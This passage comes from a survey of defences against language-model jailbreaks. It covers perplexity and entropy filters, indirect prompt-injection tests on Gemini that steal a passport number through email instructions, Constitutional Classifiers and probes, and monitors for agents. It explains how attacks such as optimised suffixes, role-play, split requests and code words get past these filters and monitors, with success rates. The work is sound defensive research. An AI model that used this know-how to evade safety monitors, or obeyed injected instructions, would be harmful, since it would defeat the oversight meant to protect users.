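The word-pair filter raised the median compute needed for an attack by about 1.5 times, and the model-based filter raised it by about 6.8 times. The attacker can check word pairs in a table, but the model-based filter requires a language model to score every candidate. Since the attack was equally successful in the end, Boreiko and colleagues argue that the extra compute creates a false sense of security. For example, a laboratory that allows 10¹⁷ operations per request would probably report that the word-pair filter fails often. It might report that the model-based filter mostly holds, although an attacker with more compute would break it just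 as often.

Jain and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They argue that a realistic attacker has a limited computing budget, that attacks on text already take a lot of computation, and that a defence which "dramatically increases this budget is of value". They would define the attacker by this budget, much as research on images limits how much an attacker can change an image.

Whether a factor of 6.8 matters depends on the price of an attack. If a processor costs $2 an hour, the attack costs about $0.19 per request without a filter and $1.30 with the model-based filter. An extra dollar won't deter somebody who wants a single dangerous answer, but 100,000 harmful outputs, each needing its own suffix, would cost about $130,000 instead of $19,000, which might well deter an attacker.

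Such an attacker would try to avoid computing each suffix from scratch. Boreiko and colleagues note that copying a ready-made jailbreak from the internet takes no computation, although they expect developers to patch public ones. They also found that suffixes adapted to the word-pair filter on Llama2-7b often worked on larger open and closed models, so one attacker's computation can serve many others. A fixed increase in computation also gives less protection as hardware gets cheaper. If the price of computation halves every two years, an attack that is 6.8 times as expensive today will return to its old price in about five and a half years.

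Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, measured how an attack's success rate depends on the attacker's computation. They ran GCG and other suffix attacks on two families of open models, mostly on classification tasks such as recognising spam. Success rose smoothly with computation, whether or not the defender had trained the model on attacks. When the defender doubled the computation used for this training, the attacker needed less than double to keep the same success rate. This advantage was smaller with larger models, so defence might eventually require less computation than attack if that trend continues. The experiments did not measure how much computation it takes to pass a perplexity filter, but they showed no point at which more computation stopped helping the attacker.

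A defence that made success impossible at any practical search budget would support Jain's view better. *Snare* (2026) describes a defence that plants misleading dead ends in the search for a suffix. The attack success rate stayed at 0% for every budget tested, and the paper concludes that extra steps mainly add computation. That may be right, but this search could stall even if a different one would succeed. Carlini and Wagner's attack on the dropout detector, for example, often failed until they changed its objective.

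Boreiko and colleagues have the better argument about how to test a filter, because an attack's success rate at one budget is a poor guide to its success rate at a larger one. Jain and colleagues are right that cost can deter attackers. Boreiko and colleagues seem to agree to some extent, since they report the computation each attack uses and note that some attacks become prohibitively expensive. But making an attack that costs cents 1.5 or 6.8 times as expensive is weak protection.

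### Fluent suffixes and newer detectors

Later attackers built fluency into the search. *LatentBreak* (2025) tested a windowed perplexity filter that rejected 0.5% of harmless prompts. The filter stopped nearly all of the older optimised attacks, including GCG, but the paper's own more fluent attack kept much of its success rate. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) reports average perplexities of 44 to 105 for its attack prompts on four open models, well below the thresholds of 245 to 536 that would reject the 10% of real users' requests with the highest perplexity. Low perplexity does not guarantee readable text. Thompson and Sklar (2024) observed in *FLRT* that an optimiser can find prompts that a model scores as fluent but people read as nonsense.

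Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, looked for statistical traces that remain in fluent suffixes. They collected 1,012 attacks from five methods and selected 1,012 harmless prompts with the same spread of perplexities as the fluent attacks. Half of the harmless prompts came from a multilingual collection of questions. Whole-prompt perplexity had an AUC between 0.46 and 0.51 on six open models, about the same as guessing. This result follows from matching the perplexities, so it doesn't estimate how well the filter would work on ordinary traffic. The best windowed filter for each model still had an AUC of 0.77 to 0.91, so many of the attacks must contain short stretches that stand out.

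Their own detector calculates Shannon entropy from the next-token probabilities, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. Jedi also used Shannon entropy, but calculated it from the pixels of an image.

Each conversation begins with the operator's fixed instructions, known as the system prompt, and the detector uses the entropies there as its baseline. For each token t of the user's message, it calculates how far the entropy lies above the baseline's median, in units of the baseline's normal spread. It adds these values Z up as it goes along, never letting the total fall below zero:

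Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Zₜ)

The detector raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold. A single value of 3 raises W by 3, and below-average values soon bring it back down. A suffix of 20 tokens, each 0.8 above the baseline, raises W by 16, even though no single token looks unusual.

The detector's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.91. On LLaMA-2-7B, it was 0.88, compared with 0.77 for the best windowed filter. The reported figures imply that, at the thresholds that best balanced missed attacks against false alarms, the detector flagged about 22% of the harmless prompts and the windowed filter about 42%. Both rates would be far too high in ordinary use, but these prompts were designed to be unusually hard.

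Most of the improvement came from the running total. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues applied it to the ordinary surprise of each token, the quantity that perplexity averages, the AUC on LLaMA-2-7B rose to 0.92, higher than with entropy. The token probabilities therefore contained more evidence of an attack than methods using fixed windows had detected. An adaptive attacker could presumably reduce that evidence too. Some attacks in the benchmark targeted perplexity or a safety classifier, but none targeted the running total. All six models date from 2023 or 2024, so the figures may not apply to the leading models of 2026.

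Alshaalan and Rodrigues also used the entropy detector to save computation. LLaMA Guard, a language model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe, took about half a second per prompt on a powerful graphics processor. In a stream of 17,297 prompts, 4.2% of them attacks, they sent a prompt to LLaMA Guard only if the detector flagged it. At settings that kept overall accuracy about the same, this avoided 34% to 42% of the calls, depending on the version of LLaMA Guard.

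This saving is risky because LLaMA Guard never examines the prompts that the first check lets through. All the attacks in that stream had optimised suffixes. Alshaalan and Rodrigues found that malicious requests without a suffix have about the same entropy as ordinary ones, so many of them would skip the classifier that could recognise their content. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) found a similar gap in a perplexity filter. In 3,000 tests with fluent attacks that relied on meaning, the filter flagged nothing at any of five thresholds, and 346 of the attacks succeeded.

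### False alarms and production use

At least one company, NVIDIA, offers perplexity checks for production systems. They are part of NeMo Guardrails, a software library that developers use to add safety checks to chatbots. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Detection Heuristics* presents the checks as a fast and cheap alternative to having a language model review every prompt. Its *Jailbreak Protection* describes two checks, both scored with a version of GPT-2, and gives their error rates. The documents don't show how many developers use these checks.

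The first check applies to prompts of more than 20 words. It measures the perplexity of the beginning and the end of the prompt separately and rejects the prompt if either is above about 1,846. According to NVIDIA, the check catches 49 of 50 GCG attacks and rejects 0.04% of harmless prompts. But NVIDIA set the threshold at the second-lowest score among those same 50 attacks, so catching 49 was guaranteed and doesn't show how many new GCG attacks the check would catch. An attacker who knows the threshold can also try to stay below it.

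The second check divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and rejects high values, so it flags long, predictable text, unlike a normal perplexity filter, which flags unpredictable text. This makes some sense for jailbreaks written by people, which can be long and fluent. With NVIDIA's default threshold, it catches 31% of jailbreaks and rejects 7.4% of harmless prompts. Many of the harmless prompts it rejected resembled system prompts.

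The measured false-positive rates differ enormously, mostly because researchers chose different thresholds and different harmless text.

| Filter | Harmless text | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Whole prompt (Jain and colleagues) | English instructions | 6.3% |
| Windows of ten tokens (Jain and colleagues) | English instructions | 8.9% |
| Word pairs (Boreiko and colleagues) | English instructions | About 0.1% |
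| Beginning and end (NVIDIA) | Mixed English prompts | 0.04% |
| Length divided by perplexity (NVIDIA) | Mixed English prompts | 7.4% |

NVIDIA warns that both of its checks produce many more false alarms on code and on languages other than English. Boreiko and colleagues measured the effect of language by translating their 300 harmful requests and counting how many the word-pair filter rejected. None of the requests contained an attack string, so the language alone caused each rejection. The filter rejected 0.3% of the English originals, 68.7% of the Finnish translations and none of the Chinese ones.

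They attribute the differences in rejection rates to grammar. Finnish, Hungarian, Polish and Czech, which had rates between 52% and 69%, have many forms of each word, so any particular pair of tokens is rare. But French, which they class as simple, had a rate of 37.7%, while Turkish and Russian, which they class as hard, had rates of 17.3% and 1.0%.

The alphabet fits the results better. Every Latin-alphabet language in the test except English had a rate of at least 17%, while none of the four languages in other scripts (Russian, Japanese, Korean and Chinese) exceeded 1%. A likely reason is that the filter divides by how often the first token of a pair occurs. A fragment of a Finnish word also occurs very often in English text, so its Finnish continuation looks extremely rare. Chinese characters occur mostly in Chinese text, so their usual continuations look common. If this is right, a rate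 of zero may partly mean that the filter is too lenient in non-Latin scripts. The translation test could not reveal this because it included no attacks.

A service with users in many countries would need a separate threshold for each language, or counts from a more balanced collection of text. Even then, the operator would have to decide how many harmless prompts to reject. *Speedbumps* (2026), a study of attacks on a technique for speeding up language models, still calls perplexity detection only somewhat effective and notes that false positives are a drawback of deploying such filters.

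NVIDIA's checks take 115 to 157 milliseconds per prompt on a GPU and two to three seconds on a CPU. If the server that runs them stops responding, the system lets every prompt through. It logs the failure but reports no error to the application. NVIDIA therefore advises operators to monitor the server and also use checks that do not depend on an outside service.

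## Attacks in ordinary language: tests on Gemini and on open models

Many jailbreaks rely on the meaning of fluent sentences, so they contain no strange string for a perplexity filter to catch. Some attackers present the forbidden request as part of a role-play, or give the model a persona with unusual permissions. Others ask about a hypothetical case, reword the request in terms the model has not learned to refuse, or open with an instruction that changes how the model treats what follows. An attacker can also spread a request over several turns, each harmless by itself, so someone checking each message separately might find nothing to object to.

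*Breaking the Assumptions*, a preprint from August 2026, calls such attacks semantic and defines them by two conditions. The text must be fluent, with a perplexity in the ordinary range, and it must contain no short piece whose removal would make the attack fail. The second condition is a problem for Erase-and-Check, a defence that deletes more and more tokens from the end of a prompt and runs a harmful-content filter on what remains. If the prompt is a forbidden request followed by an optimised suffix, one of the deletions leaves the bare request, which the filter can recognise. A role-play has no separate suffix to delete. In the preprint's tests, 13.2% of attacks succeeded whether the defence deleted an average of 40, 118 or 198 tokens.

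### Instructions hidden in email

When an assistant reads a user's email, a stranger can send a message containing instructions for the assistant, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports Google DeepMind's tests of such attacks. The instructions need not look odd, because they could be legitimate if the user had typed them.

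In a typical test, a simulated user has mentioned a passport number earlier in the conversation and now asks Gemini to summarise the latest email. The email contains an instruction to send the number to the attacker. The attack succeeds only if Gemini calls its send function with the right address and number. In other tests, the instruction arrives in a calendar invitation, or the secret to be stolen is a social security number or a password reset token. The attacker knows neither the secret nor the conversation, so one text has to work on many users. For each scenario, the researchers generated 2,000 conversations, optimised the attack text on some of them and measured its success on 500 others. They report only the best text from each search method.

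Two of the methods produce readable text. In Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), a language model writes instructions and revises the promising ones, using only Gemini's answers. In Actor-Critic, one model writes instructions and another suggests improvements, guided by the probability that Gemini assigns to the function call the attacker wants. The third method, Beam Search, starts with a readable instruction and appends random tokens, keeping those that raise that probability.

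Shi and colleagues set a perplexity filter to flag 1% of harmless emails. It caught 75% of the Beam Search texts aimed at Gemini 1.5 Flash, the smaller model, and 69% of those aimed at Gemini 1.5 Pro. It caught none of the TAP or Actor-Critic texts aimed at either model.

Catching most of the unreadable texts gave little protection. On Gemini 2.0, with the filter at the same false-positive rate, the best Beam Search text succeeded 97.8% of the time, compared with 98.6% without a filter. An attacker can make several texts and needs only one that passes. If each has a one-in-four chance of passing, there is a 94% chance that at least one of ten passes.

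The table shows how eight defences did on Gemini 2.0 when the attacker tried to steal a passport number through a calendar invitation. Fixed texts come from attacks on the undefended model, and adapted texts from attacks on the defended one. Each figure is the best text's success rate in per cent. The readable columns show the better result from TAP and Actor-Critic, which reached 100% without a defence.

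| Defence | Readable, fixed | Readable, adapted | Beam Search, fixed | Beam Search, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of injections in the prompt | 67.6 | 98.4 | 34.4 | 66.6 |
| Markers throughout the untrusted text | 75.2 | 82.4 | 13.0 | 64.8 |
| Paraphrase of the untrusted text | 77.4 | 95.2 | 17.6 | 4.8 |
| Warning after the untrusted text | 5.8 | 10.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Perplexity filter | 99.8 | 75.0 | 97.8 | 68.0 |
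| Gemini checks for an injection itself | 44.2 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 66.2 |
| Classifier that sees the untrusted text | 68.2 | 10.8 | 0.4 | 14.8 |
| Classifier that sees only the user's request and Gemini's response | 0.4 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

In 16 of the 24 combinations of defence and search method, the adapted text succeeded at least as often as the fixed one. Against the markers, for instance, adapting raised Actor-Critic's success rate from 18% to 82%. In the other eight, adapting made the attack worse. TAP's success rate against the perplexity filter fell from 99.8% to 62.4%. Shi and colleagues suspect that a defended model can give the search poor guidance, much as the dropout detector did for Carlini and Wagner. An attacker can use whichever text works better, so the highest figure in each row is the fairest measure of a defence. By that measure, the perplexity filter was the weakest of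 the eight defences.

Two defences held up well, and neither relies on the attack looking unnatural. One is a warning to Gemini not to reveal private information, which would also hinder users who want it to share some. The other is a classifier that checks whether Gemini's action fits the user's request, without using the attacker's text as input. If the user asked for a summary and Gemini tries to rewrite a calendar entry, the classifier can detect the mismatch however natural the attacker's wording is. But it could fail if the user had asked for something similar to the attacker's goal, such as forwarding work emails. Shi and colleagues have not yet measured how many legitimate actions it would block.

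They estimate that producing a highly successful text against Gemini 2.0 Flash costs less than $10. The cost per theft can be far lower because the same text works on many users. If 1,000 people's assistants read a $10 text that works 95% of the time, each stolen number costs the attacker about one cent. However, the tests used the model without the guardrails that Google places around the public version, so real attacks would be harder.

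The readable texts' success also depended partly on their exact wording. When another model paraphrased the email first, Actor-Critic's success rate on Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 98% to 1%, and TAP's from 82% to 40%. Translating TAP's texts for Gemini 2.0 into German, Spanish, French and Chinese mostly made them less successful. The search had apparently found both a persuasive pretext and phrasings that suited the model. But paraphrasing is not a reliable defence, because TAP succeeded 95% of the time on Gemini 2.0 after adapting to it.

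### Six defences against public jailbreaks

In the Gemini tests, programs wrote the attacks. For *Breaking the Assumptions*, the researchers instead collected 100 prompts from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit and Discord, and added some of their own. They ran the prompts on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, with and without defences. These runs and a separate set of multi-turn conversations produced 13,800 records.

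Without a defence, four of the models refused all 100 prompts, while Phi-4 complied with 24 and Granite 4.1 with 56. The average attack success rate across all the models was 13.3%. With each of the five defences that examine single prompts, the average was between 10.7% and 16.0%.

The researchers conclude that defences sometimes make models less safe. Their main example is SmoothLLM, which scrambles some characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a vote on the answers. With SmoothLLM, the attack success rate on Phi-4 rose from 24% to 38%, a difference that would arise by chance about 3% of the time. But the researchers made 30 comparisons and did not correct for this. The success rate on Gemma 4 also rose from 0% to 5% with the perplexity filter, which can block a prompt but cannot make a model answer it. Differences of a few points therefore probably reflect variation between runs.

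The perplexity score flagged none of the 3,000 records, which come from the same 100 prompts tested on six models at five thresholds. The 346 successful jailbreaks among them are therefore mostly repeats of about 70 combinations of prompt and model. The score flagged nothing partly because prompts are classed as semantic only if their perplexity is ordinary. A cruder check in the same defence, based on token ratios, stopped 803 records, but the researchers did not test how many harmless prompts it would stop.

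The sixth defence monitors whole conversations. Like Alshaalan and Rodrigues's detector, it keeps a running total that cannot fall below zero, but it adds one value per turn instead of one per token. To get that value, it divides the probability of the turn's harmfulness score in a harmful conversation by its probability in a harmless one, then takes the natural logarithm. If each score is twice as likely in a harmful conversation, four turns raise the total from zero to ln 16, or about 2.8. If each score is slightly more likely in a harmless conversation, the total stays at zero, even if the four turns together amount to a forbidden request.

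Of 6,000 four-turn conversations, 2,526 ended in a successful jailbreak, and the monitor missed 2,220 of these, or 87.9%. It also raised an alarm in 15.1% of the conversations that did not end in a jailbreak, slightly more often than in those that did. The preprint counts these alarms as false positives, but they would include alarms on attacks that the model refused, so the figure may not show how often the monitor would interrupt harmless users.

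The monitor's developers had reported a 93% success rate on their own benchmark, where the individual steps were more suspicious. They had not specified how to add up evidence over a conversation, so the auditors chose to use a running total. A keyword list scored half of the conversations and a language model scored the other half, but the auditors pooled the results. If successful jailbreaks were equally common in both halves and the keyword list caught none, the language model would still have caught only about 24% of those in its half.

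These results come from a preprint that tested models running locally, without the moderation that commercial services add. The researchers did not adapt the prompts to the defences, so a determined attacker might do better. Developers may also have trained their models to refuse well-known public jailbreaks, which could explain why four models refused every one. Attacks in the four-turn conversations succeeded against those four models 5% to 76% of the time.

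### Did filters push attackers towards ordinary language?

Perplexity filters gave attackers who already had an optimiser a clear reason to make its output more fluent. But the filters cannot be why ordinary-language attacks began. When Alon and Kamfonas proposed one of the first perplexity filters in 2023, their test set already contained jailbreaks that people had written.

Readable attacks can also take fewer queries than unreadable ones, even when there is no filter to evade. In tests by Shi and colleagues on the undefended Gemini 2.0, TAP had a higher success rate than Beam Search in 11 of 12 scenarios. TAP needed 1,080 to 4,860 queries to Gemini, while Beam Search needed 12,519 to 250,375. TAP typically used about a tenth as many queries, although these counts exclude the computation done by the model that writes its texts. TAP also needs only Gemini's answers, whereas Beam Search needs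 access to Gemini's probabilities or a way to estimate them.

Boreiko and colleagues got the opposite result on open models, where PRS's random token swaps did far better than PAIR's readable rewrites, even without a filter. Much of the gap may be due to PAIR's use of an older model to write the rewrites. If so, readable attacks will become more effective as language models improve, even where there is no filter.

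Training the target model can also favour readable attacks. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attack texts generated using all three search methods, then ran the attacks again on the new model.

| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8 | 53.6 | 100 | 94.6 |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2 | 40.8 | 96.8 | 59.6 |
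| Beam Search | 74.8 | 4.2 | 98.6 | 0 |

Success rates fell by 47 percentage points on average, but Beam Search's rate fell far more than those of the readable methods. An attacker would therefore have good reason to use readable text against Gemini 2.5 even if there were no perplexity filter. Google's researchers also tried 1,799 prompts containing old attack texts, which succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. They note that this test alone would have made the new model look more robust than it was.

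The ease of writing ordinary-language attacks therefore seems to explain most of them better than filters do. The evidence is indirect, since none of these studies asked attackers why they chose a method. Filters probably had more influence on researchers who design optimisers, because their papers often report whether an attack evades a perplexity filter.

### Human-written and automated attacks

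People can also write attacks in ordinary language by hand, without using a program. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that human experts routinely find attacks on language models where automated methods fail.

*Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) gives a less clear comparison. Participants in its red-teaming challenge tried to make a model misbehave, and they used impersonation or fictional scenarios in 696 dialogues, 51% of the total. Success rates for the families of technique ranged from 9.4% to 17.2%. A separate category for automatic attacks had the highest success rate, even though participants lacked the time and resources to run an optimiser themselves.

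Such comparisons depend on what the researchers count. A contest may count a defence as broken if any participant gets through, whereas a test of a program usually gives its success rate per request. If each of 20 people has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 88%. People also choose which requests and tactics to try, and they can drop an idea that isn't working.

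*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a program that rewrote harmful requests as narratives to get them past a monitor. Several rounds of adaptation did no better than repeating the first round. Because rewriting could make a request harmless, the researchers counted a success only if the monitor missed the prompt and an automatic judge found the answer harmful. The judge compared that answer with the one a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original request.

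### How rare failures add up

Repetition works partly because a language model usually picks its words at random from a probability distribution. A prompt that it refuses almost every time may occasionally get a harmful answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the probability of such an answer the prompt's elicitation probability. If n prompts have elicitation probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, and the model answers each once, then

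chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If every prompt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 10% after 100 prompts and 63% after 1,000. In practice, the probabilities vary a lot, and a few prompts can account for most of the risk. Suppose 999 prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a failure and one has a 1 in 20 chance. The chance of at least one failure is then about 6%, and the one high-risk prompt contributes about 5 percentage points of that.

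A small test will usually miss such a prompt, so Jones and colleagues estimate how dangerous the worst prompt in a larger set will be. They write Q(n) for the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. For large n, they expect it to follow

−ln Q(n) ≈ C × n^(−k)

where C and k are positive constants that they fit to the ten highest probabilities in the test. For example, suppose Q is 1 in a million for n = 100 and 1 in 10,000 for n = 1,000. The logarithm has shrunk by a third, and it shrinks by another third with each further factor of ten. The formula then predicts about 1 in 460 for n = 10,000 and 1 in 60 for n = 100,000. A developer who had tested only 100 prompts would probably have seen no failure at all.

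To check the method, the researchers had a model without safety training write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They tested the prompts on two Claude models and the corresponding base models. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Forecasts of the chance of at least one failure were rougher, typically off by a factor of about 20 even with 1,000 test prompts. Most of these experiments defined failure as producing one particular harmful sentence, which is easy to measure but leaves out other harmful answers. A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled whole answers and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

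The prompts in these experiments sought dangerous information but did not have to contain odd strings, and the risk grew only because there were more of them. An oddness test would give no more reason to flag the prompt that worked than the thousands that failed. The forecasts also assume that later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. An attacker who learns from each refusal breaks that assumption and may need far fewer attempts.

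## Classifiers that judge content instead of oddness

A monitor can use a trained classifier to judge what the user asks for and what the model produces, rather than testing for strange text or relying on a human reader. Fluent wording alone then gives an attacker no protection. An attacker can make a prompt look exactly like ordinary ones, but someone who wants instructions for making a weapon must eventually receive an answer that contains them. Ordinary users rarely receive such answers, so attacks and ordinary conversations still differ greatly when the classifier also checks the answer. The total variation limit therefore allows a high detection rate.

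### Training from a written list of rules

The fullest published account of such a system is *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The paper describes one classifier that checks prompts and another that checks answers, both of them language models that Anthropic fine-tuned for the task.

Developers generate the training data from a "constitution", a plain-English list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the restricted list includes purifying restricted chemicals, while the permitted list includes explaining school chemistry. A language model without safety training writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Other programs then translate and paraphrase these texts or wrap them in known jailbreak techniques, so the classifier is trained on many versions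 of the same harmful request, all with the same label. To cover a new danger, the developers edit the list and generate new data. The permitted list limits false alarms, since a classifier trained only on restricted chemistry might learn to flag all chemistry.

The answer classifier works while the model is still writing. After each token t, it computes a number zₜ, from which it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful:

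σ(zₜ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−zₜ))

The system stops the answer as soon as an estimate exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, the estimates 0.2, 0.4 and 0.95 would end the answer at the third token. A later low estimate cannot restart the answer, so during training the researchers gradually switched from using the current estimate to using the highest one so far.

### Two results from two different systems

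Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions in a field. They focused on universal jailbreaks because someone without expertise would need reliable help with many steps. The researchers estimate that about 183 active participants spent a total of 4,720 hours on the attacks (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417), but this relies partly on self-reported hours and may be too high.

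None of the 113 reports answered all ten test questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model gives, though nine answered more than six. When the researchers required about the same detail as an unprotected model, no participant answered more than six questions, even with all their reports combined. One report had seemed to succeed completely, but only because a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer.

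But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a real service. An improved version, with smaller classifiers and many more harmless examples, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. It increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. In automated tests, it blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds it had not been trained on, compared with 14% for the model alone.

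No large group of people attacked the version with the low refusal rate, although the paper's abstract reports that rate close to the hours of attack testing. That version covered only chemical weapons. With the prototype's broader rules, which included biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the improved method had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%.

### Checking the question and answer together

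*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a later test that filled this gap. People attacked a system that had separate prompt and answer classifiers and refused only 0.073% of real traffic. They found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got the system to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions, and the people who found them reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. The 2025 prototype's resistance had probably depended a lot on how much it refused.

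Two kinds of attack exploited the separation between the classifiers. Some attackers scattered pieces of a request through harmless material and left the model to reassemble them. Others had the model answer in code words or metaphors, which a classifier could not interpret without seeing the question. Neither method requires odd-looking text, although some of these attacks used obvious ciphers.

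The researchers replaced both classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt and then keeps checking the answer alongside the prompt. The prompt can show, for example, that a strange story about cooking uses cooking terms to stand for something else. The change required no special training, because the existing prompt classifier also worked well on whole exchanges. It increased the computation needed by half, because a larger model now had to check every answer.

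### A cheap check before a costly one

To reduce compute, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller classifier in front of the larger one. It checks every exchange and passes on about 10% of them. If the larger classifier uses one unit of compute per exchange and the smaller one uses a third of a unit, the average is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The system can tolerate many false alarms from the smaller classifier because each one only triggers a check by the larger one.

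An attack that the first check misses never reaches the second. Putting an entropy detector in front of LLaMA Guard had the same weakness, but here the first check also judges content. Cunningham and colleagues set its threshold so that it sent the vast majority of attacks collected in earlier tests on to the second check.

Their final version uses a linear probe for the first check. The probe calculates a weighted sum of values that the guarded model already computes while writing its answer. The paper estimates that a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs 8 billion, or about 21,000 times as many.

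A probe has trouble with harmful answers that begin harmlessly. If a harmful and a harmless training answer share the same opening, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a probability of 0.5 throughout it. The researchers therefore average the probe's output over 16 tokens to get z̄ₜ and weight each position's error by

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ)

A position with an output of 4 counts about 3,000 times as much as one with an output of −4. The probe therefore receives almost no penalty for rating a harmless opening as harmless, but a large one for a confident false alarm.

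When the probe is suspicious, a larger classifier checks the exchange, and the system combines their outputs:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

On recorded attacks, the two outputs agreed less than the outputs of two separate classifiers did, so a disguise that fools one output is less likely to fool the other.

| System | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities |
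|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 0.073% | 100 | 695,000 | 13 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 150 | 226,000 | 2 |
| Small classifier, then large one | 0.036% | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 |
| Probe, then large classifier | 0.050% | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 |

If the system in the first row added about as much compute as the 23.7% reported in 2025, the final version would add less than 1%. The refusal rate improved less than the paper's comparison of 0.05% with 0.38% suggests. The 0.38% figure came from a different implementation and counted conversations instead of queries, so the first row of the table is a fairer baseline. At 0.05%, a service with a million inputs a day would refuse about 500 of them, some of which may be real attacks.

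The evidence for greater robustness is weaker because it rests on only a few discovered vulnerabilities. If the exchange classifier were no more robust than the older system, it would still have about a one in four chance of doing this well. Together, the three newer systems had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older one. If they were all equally robust, a gap that large in the newer systems' favour would occur about one time in 20. This calculation ignores changes in the questions, the rewards and the model under attack.

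People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final version. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find and did not work on all eight questions. Participants in the reward programme also found no universal jailbreak for the version with a small classifier in front of a larger one, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### What a disguise costs the attacker

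A natural-looking prompt can pass an oddness test, but to get past a classifier that judges content, a prompt has to hide its purpose from the classifier while staying clear enough for the target model to give a useful answer. The answer may also need to be disguised in a form the attacker can decode.

Cunningham and colleagues measured how much two such attacks damage a model's answers. Claude Opus 4 got 74.2% of the questions right on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions with four options each, when the questions weren't disguised. It got 32.3% right under the first attack and 49% under the second. Since guessing gives 25%, the first attack removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second removed about half.

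Such losses matter more when a task has many steps. Sharma and colleagues use a simple model in which an attacker needs help with a series of independent steps. If there are ten steps and the GPQA scores are the chances of getting each one right, all ten would be right about 5% of the time without a disguise and 0.08% under the milder attack. Someone without expertise also wouldn't know which answers were wrong. But real attackers can ask again or consult other sources, and multiple-choice questions are only a rough stand-in for practical instructions.

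The red-teaming prompts from 2025 show a similar effect. When Sharma and colleagues gave a random sample of them to a model without safety training or classifiers, only about 16% got an answer with at least half the usual detail. They suspect that participants, trying to get past the classifiers, had changed the questions so much that the answers no longer addressed the original ones. With both classifiers, 0.5% of the prompts got that much detail.

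Many of the most successful reports relied on harmless-sounding paraphrases or very long answers. These could score well because the automatic grader checked for expected facts and phrases, and a long technical answer contains many of them. Sharma and colleagues believe such answers often scored much higher than their helpfulness warranted.

None of this shows that disguising an attack must reduce the model's performance by some minimum amount. One of the two attacks reduced performance on GPQA far less than the other, and Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find new ones that reduce it even less.

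### Judging what an agent does

When a model acts as an agent that sends emails or changes files, a monitor can judge its actions as well as the text around them. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, October 2026) compared these approaches on about 6,200 machine-written transcripts. In some, the user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests. In others, a malicious instruction appears in something the agent reads, as in the tests on Gemini.

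Two monitors received the whole conversation so far. One rated how malicious its tasks were overall, and the other rated the agent's current action. On split-up goals, they did about equally well, with AUCs of 0.960 and 0.952. On injected instructions, the monitor that rated tasks had an AUC of 0.521, barely better than chance, while the one that rated actions had 0.985. The harmless transcripts in this part of the benchmark contained the same malicious instructions, but the agent refused them, so judging the text alone could not separate these transcripts from the harmful ones.

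Even the monitors of actions raised many false alarms in conversations where the agent refused to do harm. The researchers set thresholds to flag at most 10% of ordinary harmless transcripts, but on most models the monitors flagged 28% to 48% of conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. The alarms nearly always came before the refusal, in response to earlier steps.

Pramod and colleagues also tested whether rewording helps an attacker. For each attack type, they took 40 harmful transcripts that a monitor had caught and had a language model rewrite them. The model had up to five attempts, and after each failure they showed it what had triggered the monitor. A rewrite counted only if it was still harmful.

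| Monitor | Threshold | Injected instructions that evaded it | Split-up goals that evaded it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall intent | 5 out of 10 | 5 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| Agent's action | 5 out of 10 | 2 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Agent's action | Set for 10% false positives | 0 of 40 | 1 of 40 |

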